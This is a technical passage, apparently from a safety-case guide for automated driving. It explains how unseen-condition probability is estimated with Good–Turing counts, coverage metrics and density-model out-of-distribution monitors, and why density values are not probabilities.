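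Pal and colleagues tested the measure on recordings from wearable motion sensors and a public sample of 275 hospital admissions, not on driving data. One of the sensor datasets, PAMAP2, supplied 1,533 five-second windows from two people. Dividing the activities more finely, by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, raised the number of kinds from 14 to 78 and increased the blind-spot mass. In both the hospital data and a still finer division of the researchers' own sensor data, 95% of the mass belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

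The researchers see this agreement as a sign that poor coverage is a general property of machine-learning systems in use. The evidence is weak because the percentage depends on how finely they divided each dataset, and 275 admissions spread over many diagnoses will leave most diagnoses with few examples. They also used recorded frequencies in their calculations, which assign zero probability to any kind missing from the data. In the example above, this method would omit the last term and give 0.0083 instead of 0.0103. For τ = 1 it would always give zero, so a maker should use the leave-one-out version.

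### Coverage percentages

Developers often report a coverage percentage, and readers may take the remainder for the unseen mass. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, define four such percentages and calculate them for highD, using ten categories of scenario:

- Tag coverage measures whether each relevant feature, such as a truck or a vehicle on the left, occurs often enough in each category.
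- Time coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario.
- Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario.
- Actor-over-time coverage is the average share of the time a road user is relevant, such as while it is close to the car, during which it is part of a scenario.

Tag coverage was 100% when the researchers required ten examples of each combination, and fell when they required many more. Time coverage was only about 75%. In the other 25% of moments, no vehicle's behavior matched any of the ten categories, and often no other vehicle was nearby. The researchers note that a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise time coverage to 100%.

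That change would make the catalogue describe the recordings better, but it would add no information about roads that nobody recorded. All four percentages compare a list with data already collected. They help find gaps in the list, which the estimator should fill before counting kinds. De Gelder and colleagues leave the question of whether the data are complete to future work.

Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, measured coverage as an area instead. They plotted 13,599 road users from inD, another set of drone recordings, by their speed on entering and leaving the scene, and drew a small ellipse around each point. The ellipses covered 81.52% of the area that, according to a fitted curve, they would cover with unlimited data. The remaining 18.48% is a share of that area, not a probability, and may consist of rare combinations of speeds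 that together make up far less than 18.48% of traffic.

### How finely to divide conditions

The Good–Turing estimate depends on the list of kinds, because the list determines what counts as unseen. The estimated unseen mass is 0 if all trips belong to a single kind and 1 if every trip is its own kind. The table shows three invented lists applied to the same 10,000 trips.

| Trips sorted by | Kinds seen once | Estimated unseen mass |
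|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0 | 0 |
| Weather, road type and unusual road users | 25 | 0.0025 |
| All of these, plus street and hour | 6,000 | 0.6 |

For a safety case, a workable rule is to put two conditions into the same kind only if a successful test in one is good evidence about the other. Rain at 3 mm and at 4 mm an hour would usually be one kind, while a pedestrian and a scooter rider would be two. Pal and colleagues note that merging kinds can only lower the result, so a coarse list gives a lower bound for a finer one. Whoever makes the estimate should fix the list before counting and also report the result for a slightly finer one, so that a reviewer can see how much the result depends on the choice of list.

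The estimate is usually too low when trips are not independent. If a street festival affects 30 trips on one evening, it does not count as a kind seen once, although the fleet has met only one festival. Leaving out whole days instead of single trips corrects for this. Suppose 60 kinds each occur on only one day, 25 of them on a single trip each and the other 35 on 155 trips altogether. When each day is left out in turn, 180 of the 10,000 trips involve a kind not seen on any other day. The estimate is then 0.018, about seven times the 0.0025 found by leaving out single trips. The log also has to come from the mix of conditions that the fleet will meet in future. Hauer and colleagues note that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains.

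A new kind of condition counts only if labellers recognise it as new. If they file half of the kinds seen once under familiar names, such as labelling a scooter rider as a pedestrian, the count falls from 50 to 25 and the estimate halves. Labelling mistakes can also raise the estimate, since a misspelt category looks like a kind seen once. Checking the 25 trips behind the estimate takes an afternoon, but finding new kinds mislabelled as familiar takes much longer. If a second team re-examines 1,000 random trips and finds no overlooked kinds, up to 0.3% of trips could still contain one, at 95% confidence. This is more than the estimate of 0.25%, so an audit this small cannot show that the labels are good enough.

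The unseen mass includes both harmless and dangerous novelties. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind by its risk, but nobody can weight a kind that nobody has imagined. The kinds seen once help somewhat, because each was new when the vehicle met it. If the vehicle made a dangerous error on 2 of those 25 trips, before the developers had changed anything in response, the estimated chance of an error caused by a new kind is 2/10,000 per trip, with a 95% upper bound of about 6/10,000. This estimate could replace the assumption that every encounter with a new kind ends in failure, but 25 trips are too few to include the rarest and most severe outcomes.

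## Fitting a density model to sensor data

Unlike Good–Turing counts, which depend on labellers noticing that a condition is new, a density model needs neither labels nor a list of kinds of condition. Engineers fit the model to recorded camera images, lidar scans or other signals. It then gives each new input a density value, which is high if many recordings resemble the input and low if few do. Its main use is in a monitor that raises an alarm when the value falls below a threshold.

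Building such a monitor takes five steps: choosing the reference data, choosing the numbers that represent each input, fitting the model, scoring data held back from the fit, and setting the threshold.

### Choosing the reference data

The reference data determine what "familiar" means, so they should match the claim in the safety case. If the claim is that a pedestrian detector works on inputs like its training data, the reference should be the training set. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) mostly takes this approach, using the street images of Cityscapes. If the claim concerns the conditions that the tests cover, the reference should be the test data. For example, if a detector trained on thousands of snowy images but no test included snow, snow would be familiar relative to the training set but unfamiliar relative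 to the test data.

Training sets rarely contain conditions in the proportions found on the road. Developers may add night images until they fill half the set, even if the fleet drives at night only a quarter of the time. This does little harm when the density model is used as a monitor, which only has to treat night images as familiar, but the model's density values do not reflect how often the fleet drives at night.

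The monitor also treats faults in the reference data as normal. If 5% of the images come from a camera with a dirty lens, the monitor will probably accept dirty-lens images later, whether or not the detector works well on them.

Engineers should hold back whole drives, rather than random frames, for setting the monitor's threshold. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so randomly chosen held-out frames have close copies in the data used for fitting. The model therefore assigns them high density, which makes the threshold too strict, and the monitor raises too many false alarms on new drives.

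### Pixels, points or features

A colour image of 2048 × 1024 pixels contains 6.3 million numbers. Fitting the model directly to the pixels works poorly, although it loses no information. *Making the Flow Glow* (Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger, 2024), a study of robot vision, cites earlier work on normalizing flows, one of the two main kinds of density model. That work found that flows fitted to whole images mainly learned how pixels relate to one another and little about what the images showed.

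Most engineers therefore use features, the typically 500 to 1,500 numbers with which a neural network summarises an image. Lidar scans need a similar step, because the number of points varies between scans and most density models require inputs of a fixed length. Engineers can arrange the points in a grid or take features from a network that already processes the scans.

The features can come from the perception network. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues took them from an object detector that was already running on their robot, which added almost no computing time. However, the monitor cannot respond to anything the detector's features leave out, and engineers have to refit it whenever they retrain the detector. The alternative is a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for general use. It takes more computing power, but it also works when the supplier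 keeps the detector's internals secret.

Hand-designed features are a third option. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, described each image by 12 measures, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. They fitted a flow to these measures for BDD100k, a set of 100,000 American driving images. They then added darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare or rolling-shutter distortion to five images at ten intensities. The density value responded to all six faults. When they repeated the experiment with features from ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, they could not reliably detect any of the faults.

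Kees and colleagues tested five images and one small network, which is too little evidence to conclude, as they do, that learned features are unsuitable for judging image quality. In the benchmark described below, larger networks' features did reveal synthetic rain and fog. Measures such as brightness, on the other hand, can miss strange objects, since a sofa on a sunny road barely changes them. A vehicle that must detect both a dirty lens and a strange object may need both kinds of features.

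### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(x) = Σ πₖ · N(x | μₖ, Cₖ), summed over the K clusters.

Here πₖ is the weight of cluster k, μₖ is its centre and Cₖ is its covariance matrix, which describes its width and direction. The weights add up to 1. A kernel density estimate places a hill on every record, whereas a mixture uses only a few hills and fits the shape of each.

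As an invented example, suppose brightness is the only feature. Day images make up 70% of the data and have a mean brightness of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Night images make up the other 30%, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The table compares the mixture with a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

| Brightness | Scene | Mixture | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
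| 0.2 | Night | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | Dusk | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | Day | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | Low sun | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The single Gaussian gives dusk the highest density in the table, although few of the images look like dusk. The mixture gives dusk a much lower density than day or night.

The usual fitting method, expectation–maximization, alternates between two calculations. It works out how strongly each image belongs to each cluster, then uses those shares to update the weights, centres and covariances. To choose K, Keser and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion:

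AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The number of clusters, K, is chosen to give the lowest AIC, so an extra cluster is added only if it raises ln L by more than the number of parameters it adds.

With 768 features, each cluster has 768 means, 295,296 covariances and a weight, or about 296,000 parameters. The Cityscapes training set has 2,975 images, so another cluster would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 100 per image to justify its parameters. Estimating a full covariance matrix also takes more images than there are features, so 2,975 images are enough for only about three clusters. Engineers can instead reduce the number of features or ignore how they vary together. The second option cuts each cluster to 1,537 parameters but may miss unusual combinations of features.

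The advantage of a mixture is that people can inspect it. An engineer can look at the images nearest each cluster's centre and see that one cluster is, say, narrow streets in shade. But each cluster has to be an ellipsoid, and real features may not follow that shape.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow can fit more complicated shapes. It is an invertible function f that turns data x into values z = f(x) with a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. For a single feature, the change-of-variables rule gives the density of x:

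p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |f′(x)|

The second factor accounts for how f stretches some ranges of x and compresses others. Suppose a measure of lens blur is always positive and its logarithm follows a standard normal distribution. Then f(x) = ln x and f′(x) = 1/x.

| Blur x | z = ln x | p_Z(z) | 1/x | Density of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.314 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.314 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
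| 8 | 2.08 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.006 |

A direct calculation confirms the third row. The interval from 2 to 2.01 has width 0.01, which is 0.005 on the z scale. Its probability is about 0.314 × 0.005 = 0.00157, and dividing by the original width gives a density of 0.157.

With many features, the slope becomes the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives:

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J(x)|

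Calculating this determinant for an arbitrary network with hundreds of inputs would be slow. Keser and colleagues and Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues avoid the problem with affine coupling layers. Each layer splits the features into two halves, keeps the first and rescales the second:

y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The functions s and t are ordinary neural networks. If x₂ = 3, s(x₁) = 0.5 and t(x₁) = −2, then y₂ = 3 × e^0.5 − 2 ≈ 2.95. The step can be undone because y₁ equals x₁, so s and t can be recomputed from y₁. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the outputs of s, which is 0.5 here. The next layer rescales the other half.

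Engineers train the flow by adjusting s and t to maximize the average log density of the reference data. The total probability stays at 1, so raising the density near the reference data lowers it elsewhere. However, the objective does not control where the density falls, so it may remain high for some unfamiliar inputs. Flows also lack clusters that an engineer could inspect.

### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

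Other generative models do not give the density so directly. A variational autoencoder assumes that a hidden code z produced each image. The exact density would require integrating over every possible code, so the model calculates a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the model reconstructs the image from codes drawn from its encoder's distribution, q(z | x). The second penalizes the difference between that distribution and the model's prior over codes, p(z). The gap between the bound and the true log density varies from image to image, so the bound can rank images in the wrong order. If two images have log densities of −100 and −105 but gaps of 8 and 1, their bounds are −108 and −106, which makes the less likely image look more familiar.

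Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, usually train on a similar bound. Approximating the likelihood more closely requires solving a differential equation for each image, with many passes through the network. The computation time is a serious drawback for a monitor that has to keep up with a camera.

### Scoring held-out data

After fitting a model, engineers use it to score familiar images from drives held out of training and unfamiliar images from elsewhere. They most often summarize the results with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image is scored as less familiar than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

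For example, a density model might rank 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar images in this order, from highest density to lowest: five familiar, one unfamiliar, 13 familiar, four unfamiliar, one familiar, 15 unfamiliar and one familiar. The first unfamiliar image ranks below 5 familiar ones, the next four below 18 each and the last 15 below 19 each. The model therefore correctly orders 5 + 72 + 285 = 362 of the 400 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, which gives an AUROC of 0.905.

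A monitor runs at one threshold, so a score at a stated operating point is more informative. One such score is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. To catch 19 of the 20 unfamiliar images, the monitor must flag every image after the first 19 in the ranking. This also flags two of the 20 familiar images, so the false-alarm rate is 10%.

Researchers call this score FPR95, but some use the same name for a different score. Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images and report the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. In the example, a threshold that accepts 19 familiar images also accepts five unfamiliar ones, or 25%. Both calculations use the same detector, so anyone comparing two papers has to check which definition each one uses. Keser and colleagues' version is easier to use in a safety case because it is the miss rate, 1 − s, at a false-alarm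 rate of 5%.

Some papers also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which depends on the share of alarms that are correct. This score rises with the proportion of unfamiliar cases in the test set, even if the detector stays the same.

### The foundation-model benchmark

Keser and colleagues compared features from 19 versions of four vision foundation models. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, DINO and DINOv2 on unlabeled images, and Grounding DINO on finding objects that match a text. They combined each version with a Gaussian mixture, a flow and three simpler scores: average similarity to all the reference images, similarity to their mean, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the reference data.

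For most tests, the familiar images came from the Cityscapes validation set. To test new objects, the researchers used Lost and Found, which shows real obstacles on German roads, and Bravo-Synobj, in which a generative model painted objects into Cityscapes images. To test changes in appearance, they used synthetic fog, rain and lens flare, as well as real bad weather and darkness from the ACDC dataset. For the ACDC tests, the familiar images were the dataset's own clear-weather images of the same places. Two other datasets, SegmentMeIfYouCan and the Indian Driving Dataset, combined new objects with a new appearance.

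The table gives the share of unfamiliar images missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, for one strong version each of Grounding DINO (SwinB) and CLIP (RN50x64).

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO, mixture | Grounding DINO, flow | CLIP, mixture | CLIP, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles | 32% | 16% | 23% | 37% |
| Synthetic objects | 58% | 2% | 53% | 43% |
| Light synthetic fog | 79% | 36% | 76% | 67% |
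| Dense synthetic fog | 17% | 0% | 26% | 21% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 26% | 5% | 62% | 47% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Real fog | 16% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Real night | 10% | 2% | 13% | 23% |
| Real rain | 60% | 35% | 26% | 22% |
| Real snow | 24% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indian roads | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of features mattered most. On Lost and Found, the best and worst of the 19 feature sets differed by 56 to 72 percentage points when the scoring method was fixed. The best and worst of the five scoring methods typically differed by about 19 points when the features were fixed.

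The best scoring method depended on the features. With Grounding DINO features, replacing the mixture with a flow cut the miss rate for synthetic objects from 58% to 2%. On Lost and Found, however, the mixture beat the flow for 15 of the 19 feature sets. A maker should therefore test the features and density model together.

Training data explain much of the difference between feature sets. With a flow as the density model, a network with Grounding DINO's architecture trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, missed 44% of the real obstacles and 53% of the synthetic objects. Autoencoders trained only on Cityscapes, also with a flow, missed at least 65% of the real obstacles. Broader training mattered less for weather. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet missed 12% of the synthetic rain images and 25% of those with dense fog, while one trained on CLIP's data missed 16%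 and 23%. Keser and colleagues also give 53% for CLIP in fog, but that figure matches their result for the support vector machine and is probably a copying error.

The researchers also tested seven existing detectors that need access to the perception network. The best, GradNorm, missed 6% of the dense fog images and none of the synthetic rain images, but it missed 43% of the real obstacles and 94% of the synthetic objects. The other six missed between 60% and 97% of the real obstacles.

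A mixture model fitted to CLIP features had an AUROC of 0.94 on both sets of new objects, but the detector missed 23% of the images in one set and 53% in the other.

The near-perfect results on some datasets may be misleading. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually take familiar and unfamiliar images from different datasets, so they do not capture the range of situations a robot meets in use. A detector can then succeed by recognising a different camera or country. Lost and Found images of roads without obstacles would make a good control. If the monitor flagged these as often as images with obstacles, it would be responding to how the images were recorded rather than to the obstacles. The synthetic images avoid this problem because their backgrounds come from Cityscapes, but painting the objects in may leave traces that the monitor could detect.

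ACDC is a fairer test because its familiar and unfamiliar images show the same places. Grounding DINO with a flow missed 35% of the real rain images but none of the synthetic ones, which have drops on the lens. Keser and colleagues note that the real images mostly show wet roads after rain. A maker that tested only with synthetic drops would greatly overestimate its detection rate for wet roads.

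Keser and colleagues also tested whether density values predict perception failures. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel and ran them on the Indian images. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter with the highest density values. The density ranking therefore carries some information about errors, but a vehicle using this filter would have to reject three-quarters of the images to raise average overlap by about six percentage points.

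Speed may also limit the choice. On a data-centre graphics processor, the SwinB version of Grounding DINO processed 16 full-size images a second, while the larger CLIP network in the table processed 31 and the smallest CLIP network processed 64. The researchers suggest using smaller images or checking only every few frames.

### Density models of street scenes

The benchmark gives one score to a whole image. Finding the unfamiliar region within an image is harder, and *FlowCLAS* (Lee, Leveugle and colleagues, 2024) explains why flows have struggled with it. Flows work well in factory inspection, where every picture shows a similar component from the same angle. Street scenes vary in viewpoint, light and the arrangement of objects, so "normal" covers many patterns. A flow that maximises likelihood alone tends to fit fine detail and miss whole objects.

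The FlowCLAS paper tested an existing flow model, FastFlow, with DINOv2 features on 100 street images containing obstacles. When set to detect 95% of the obstacle pixels, FastFlow also flagged 94% of the normal ones. The paper's own method pastes objects from another dataset into street images and trains the flow to separate the features of the pasted objects from those of the street. At the same detection rate, it flagged only 0.7% of the normal pixels.

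This comparison exaggerates the weakness of ordinary flows. The researchers' own flow, trained without pasted objects, flagged 7.2% of the normal pixels on the same images and 23.7% on a second set of 60. The corresponding version with pasted objects flagged 1.4% and 5.0%. So pasted objects help a lot, but much of FastFlow's failure was specific to that model.

The choice of features mattered greatly here too. FlowCLAS flagged 39% of the normal pixels on the first set with DINO features and 1.9% with DINOv2 features, which came from a network of almost the same design trained on far more varied images. In the whole-image benchmark, however, DINOv2 was one of the weaker choices. A ranking from one task may not hold for the other, because a small obstacle changes the features of its own part of the image much more than it changes a summary of the whole image.

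The improvement makes FlowCLAS less suitable for estimating probabilities. Its training pushes pasted objects away from the normal data, and its final score leaves out the determinant in the change-of-variables rule, so the score is no longer the density of the image features. The score may still work well as an alarm, but the pasted objects come from existing pictures, so its performance on entirely new kinds of object needs separate evidence.

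### Braking records and image quality

Density models also work on signals other than images. In *GDFlow*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024) fitted a flow to 164 braking records from two electric car models and two drivers. They wanted to pick out records of a driver's usual braking so that adaptive cruise control could imitate it. Experts from the company had labelled more than half of the records as anomalies.

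When the model trained on half the normal records from one of the four combinations of car and driver and was tested on the rest of that combination's records, its AUROC scores were 0.64, 0.74, 0.98 and 0.66. When it trained on three combinations and was tested on the fourth, the scores were 0.60, 0.81, 0.96 and 0.61. The two highest scores are very uncertain because they come from a combination with only 15 records, about seven of them normal. The other scores are modest. An older flow, MTGFLOW, scored 0.97 on that small combination after training on data from it, but 0.22 without that data. A score this far below 0.5 means MTGFLOW usually ranked anomalies as more normal than normal braking. A maker should therefore retest a density model before using it on another vehicle.

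The braking data also show how the AUPRC can mislead. On one combination, the clustering method in existing cruise control labelled every record normal. Its AUROC was 0.5, no better than guessing, but its AUPRC was 0.94.

In this study, an anomaly is braking that differs from the driver's habit, so it has little to do with unseen operating conditions. Anomalies are also not rare, since they make up more than half of the records.

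Kees and colleagues used their image-quality flow to adjust a pedestrian detector instead of stopping the vehicle. A detector attaches a confidence to each possible pedestrian and reports those above a set level. They lowered this level for images with a low log density L:

level = ½ · tanh(0.15 · (L − 33)) + ½, with a maximum of 0.7

At L = 33 the detector reports anything above 0.5, and at L = 23 anything above about 0.05. For YOLO, a widely used detector, the average share of pedestrians found per image rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the average share of reports that were correct fell from 99.6% to 98.4%. For a second detector, the share of pedestrians found rose from 60.5% to 62.7%.

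This rule never goes above 0.7, the fixed level used for comparison, so it can only add reports. A fixed level of 0.6 would also have found more pedestrians. Even at the fixed level of 0.7, the detector tended to miss more pedestrians in images with low density values, which is better evidence that the density value is useful.

The same flow clearly separated American driving images from simulated ones, but it gave many European images values typical of the American data. The European roads and signs may have been new to the detector, but a flow fitted to brightness and sharpness cannot show that.

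### Setting the threshold

Engineers can set the threshold using familiar data alone, by scoring the held-out images and choosing the density value that, say, 1% of them fall below. Keser and colleagues propose also using a few unfamiliar examples, which can improve detection, but only of conditions similar to those examples.

A threshold set on familiar data fixes the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues fitted a flow to features of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. The flow flagged 99.5% of celebrity face images as unfamiliar, but only 41% of house number images.

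The false-alarm rate is also uncertain if the held-out set is small. With 500 independent images, a 1% threshold depends on the five lowest density values, and the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 2%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 wrongly flagged frames an hour from a camera running at ten frames a second. A vehicle therefore needs a further rule, such as raising an alarm only if at least eight of the last ten frames are below the threshold. Engineers have to measure that rule's false-alarm rate on whole drives, because consecutive frames tend to be wrongly flagged together.

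A threshold set this way does not measure how often unseen conditions occur. If engineers hold back 10,000 images and set the threshold at 1%, the monitor flags 100 of them by construction, whether every image shows the same dry motorway or 300 of them show floods. With a 5% threshold, it would flag 500 of the same images. If an engineer reports that "1% of our data is out of distribution" and enters p = 0.01 in the safety case, that value is just the chosen threshold.

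The share of images flagged in new driving can be informative because it is not fixed in advance. If the same monitor flags 1.4% of those images, the extra 0.4 percentage points could come from new conditions, a worn lens, or held-out data that resembled the fitting data too closely.

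## Why a density value is not the probability of an unseen condition

A low density value usually marks an image unlike the reference data, but it is not the probability of meeting such an image on the road. Sensor recordings also contain little information about the total probability of the conditions they lack. For both reasons, the safety case cannot take its out-of-scope probability p from recordings alone.

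### Photographs and house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They fitted Glow, a normalizing flow, to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers from SVHN. They expected the SVHN images to get lower densities because CIFAR-10 contains nothing like a house number, but the SVHN images got higher ones. When they repeated the test with a flow fitted to pictures of clothing, handwritten digits got higher densities than new pictures of clothing.

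The table gives the results in bits per dimension, calculated by taking −log₂ of the density and dividing the result by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Flow fitted to | New images from the same set | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

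A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. If densities were probabilities, a typical house-number image would be about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as probable as a typical new photograph.

Two other types of model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. Neither averaging five separately trained flows nor stopping training early helped. But a flow fitted to house numbers did not give photographs a higher density, so a maker who tried only that combination would have concluded that the method worked.

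Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the higher density of the house numbers to their lower contrast. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. The derivation is an approximation and covers only a restricted kind of flow, but an experiment supports it. The density rose when the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey, and images of a single colour scored highest. Fog also reduces contrast, and a covered lens gives an almost uniform picture, so a monitor that uses pixel densities could rate both as more familiar than an ordinary street.

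Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show that unfamiliar data can have a higher average log density than familiar data even with one variable and a perfect model. If the familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the model's average log density is −1.42 for the familiar data and −0.92 for the unfamiliar data. Over 3,072 independent variables, that gap of 0.5 would grow to about 1,500.

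Two papers from 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, still cite work on these failures.

### A density without a region

A density is an amount of probability per unit of size. To turn it into a probability, one has to sum it over a region Ω:

P(Ω) = ∫ p(x) dx, over all x in Ω

A density value does not include the size of the region. The brightness example in the previous section gave night images a density of 2.4, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1. Density also depends on the units. A density of 0.02 per km/h for a car's speed is 0.072 per m/s for the same traffic. Doubling the scale of each of 768 features divides every density value by 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹.

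Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, construct an example from 15,625 coloured pixels, each a point in a three-dimensional colour space. The black pixels spread over a cube with sides of 10. The white pixels fill a cube with sides of 1, and a few dark grey pixels fill another cube of that size.

| Pixels | Share of all pixels | Volume | Density |
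|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| White | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Dark grey | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

The equal densities the paper reports require about one pixel in a thousand to be white, but the paper states a far smaller share.

White pixels are a thousand times rarer than black ones, but both have the same density because the white pixels fill a thousandth of the space that the black ones do. A monitor that flags low densities would catch only the dark grey pixels, which a person would hardly notice among the black ones.

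The same can happen with road images. Images of streets in clear weather differ from each other far more than images of streets in thick fog do. If foggy images make up 1% of the total but occupy a millionth of the space that clear images occupy, their average density is about 10,000 times that of the clear images.

PixelCNN treats pixel values as whole numbers, so it produces a true probability, but only for one exact picture. At 3 bits per dimension, an image with 3,072 values has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷⁷⁴. The probability of a flooded street is the sum of the probabilities of all pictures that show one, which nobody can list.

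### The empty centre of a high-dimensional distribution

With many variables, the point of highest density can lie where samples almost never fall. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the log density at distance r from the centre is:

ln p(x) = −(d/2) · ln 2π − r²/2

In a 1,000-dimensional standard normal distribution, the log density is −919 at the centre and about −1,419 at a typical sample, whose squared distance from the centre is about 1,000. The density at the centre is therefore e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times as high. Yet about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ lies within a distance of 25. Probability depends on density multiplied by volume, and the volume near the centre is so small that the product is almost zero, because halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

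In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) compare this with their earlier result. A flow can generate images as well as score them. The flow fitted to photographs never generated anything resembling a house number, although it gave house numbers a higher density than photographs. The model therefore gave house numbers a high density but a probability too small for them to appear in its samples.

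### Changing the coordinates

Density also depends on the scale engineers use for a measurement. Suppose the rain rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm an hour. An engineer could record the rate, its logarithm, or its rank (the share of time with less rain). Converting between these scales loses no information but changes the densities.

| Rain, mm an hour | Density of the rate | Density of its logarithm | Density of its rank | Chance of heavier rain |
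|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 1 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 1 | 60.7% |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 0.034 | 1 | 0.67% |

On the original scale, a rainfall rate of 10 mm an hour has by far the lowest density. On the logarithmic scale, drizzle of 0.05 mm an hour has a lower density than rain of 10 mm an hour. On the rank scale, every value has a density of 1, so there is no low-density region. The last column is the same on every scale because it gives the probability of a region.

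The rank scale is the variable's own cumulative distribution function. Le Lan and Dinh use a version of this mapping for many variables to turn almost any continuous distribution into one with a density of 1 everywhere. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can give every point any chosen positive density. With two or more variables, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

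Cameras adjust brightness and contrast, software shrinks images, and neural networks turn them into features, all for reasons unrelated to how rare a condition is. These steps change the coordinates in which density is measured, so a firmware update that changes the brightness curve can change how the same drives rank by density. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that engineers have to justify their choice of representation with knowledge about the anomalies they expect, because more data and a better model cannot replace that knowledge.

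### What the recordings leave open

Everything so far would be true even of a perfect model. In practice, engineers fit the model to a limited sample, which hardly constrains the density where there is no data.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove by construction that two models can fit the training data equally well but assign different probabilities to unseen images. They draw a ball around every training image, small enough that the balls together hold at most half of the model's probability. They keep the density inside these balls unchanged and move all the remaining probability to tiny balls around other images, such as pictures of floods. The new model fits the training data as well as the old one, but at least half of its probability now lies near the flood pictures.

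Held-out images would reveal that extreme case, because most of them would get a density of zero, but they cannot reveal small transfers of probability. Moving a share ε of the probability to a region without records multiplies the density of every recorded image by 1 − ε. For small ε, this lowers the total log density of 10,000 independent held-out images by only about 10,000 × ε.

| Probability given to the empty region | Loss in total log density |
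|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| 0.0003 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 |

The models in the first two rows differ by a factor of 10,000 in how often they predict the unseen condition will occur, but their fits differ by only one unit, which is far too little to choose between them. A loss of 3.0 means the data are 20 times less probable than under a model that assigns the region zero probability, which is the 3/n rule for zero events again. For a region fixed in advance that contains no records, a neural network fitted to 10,000 images therefore supports no tighter bound than a simple count. Any lower figure comes from the model's assumptions about shape, as did the forty-fold disagreement between a flow and a kernel estimate over collisions after cut-ins.

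Kirichenko and colleagues also examined those assumptions in image flows. Each coupling layer rescales some of the pixels using a prediction from the others. The density is high when the prediction is good, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the layer learns to copy from neighbours. This works as well for handwritten digits, which the flow has never encountered, as it does for clothing. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict, which is consistent with the high scores of plain images.

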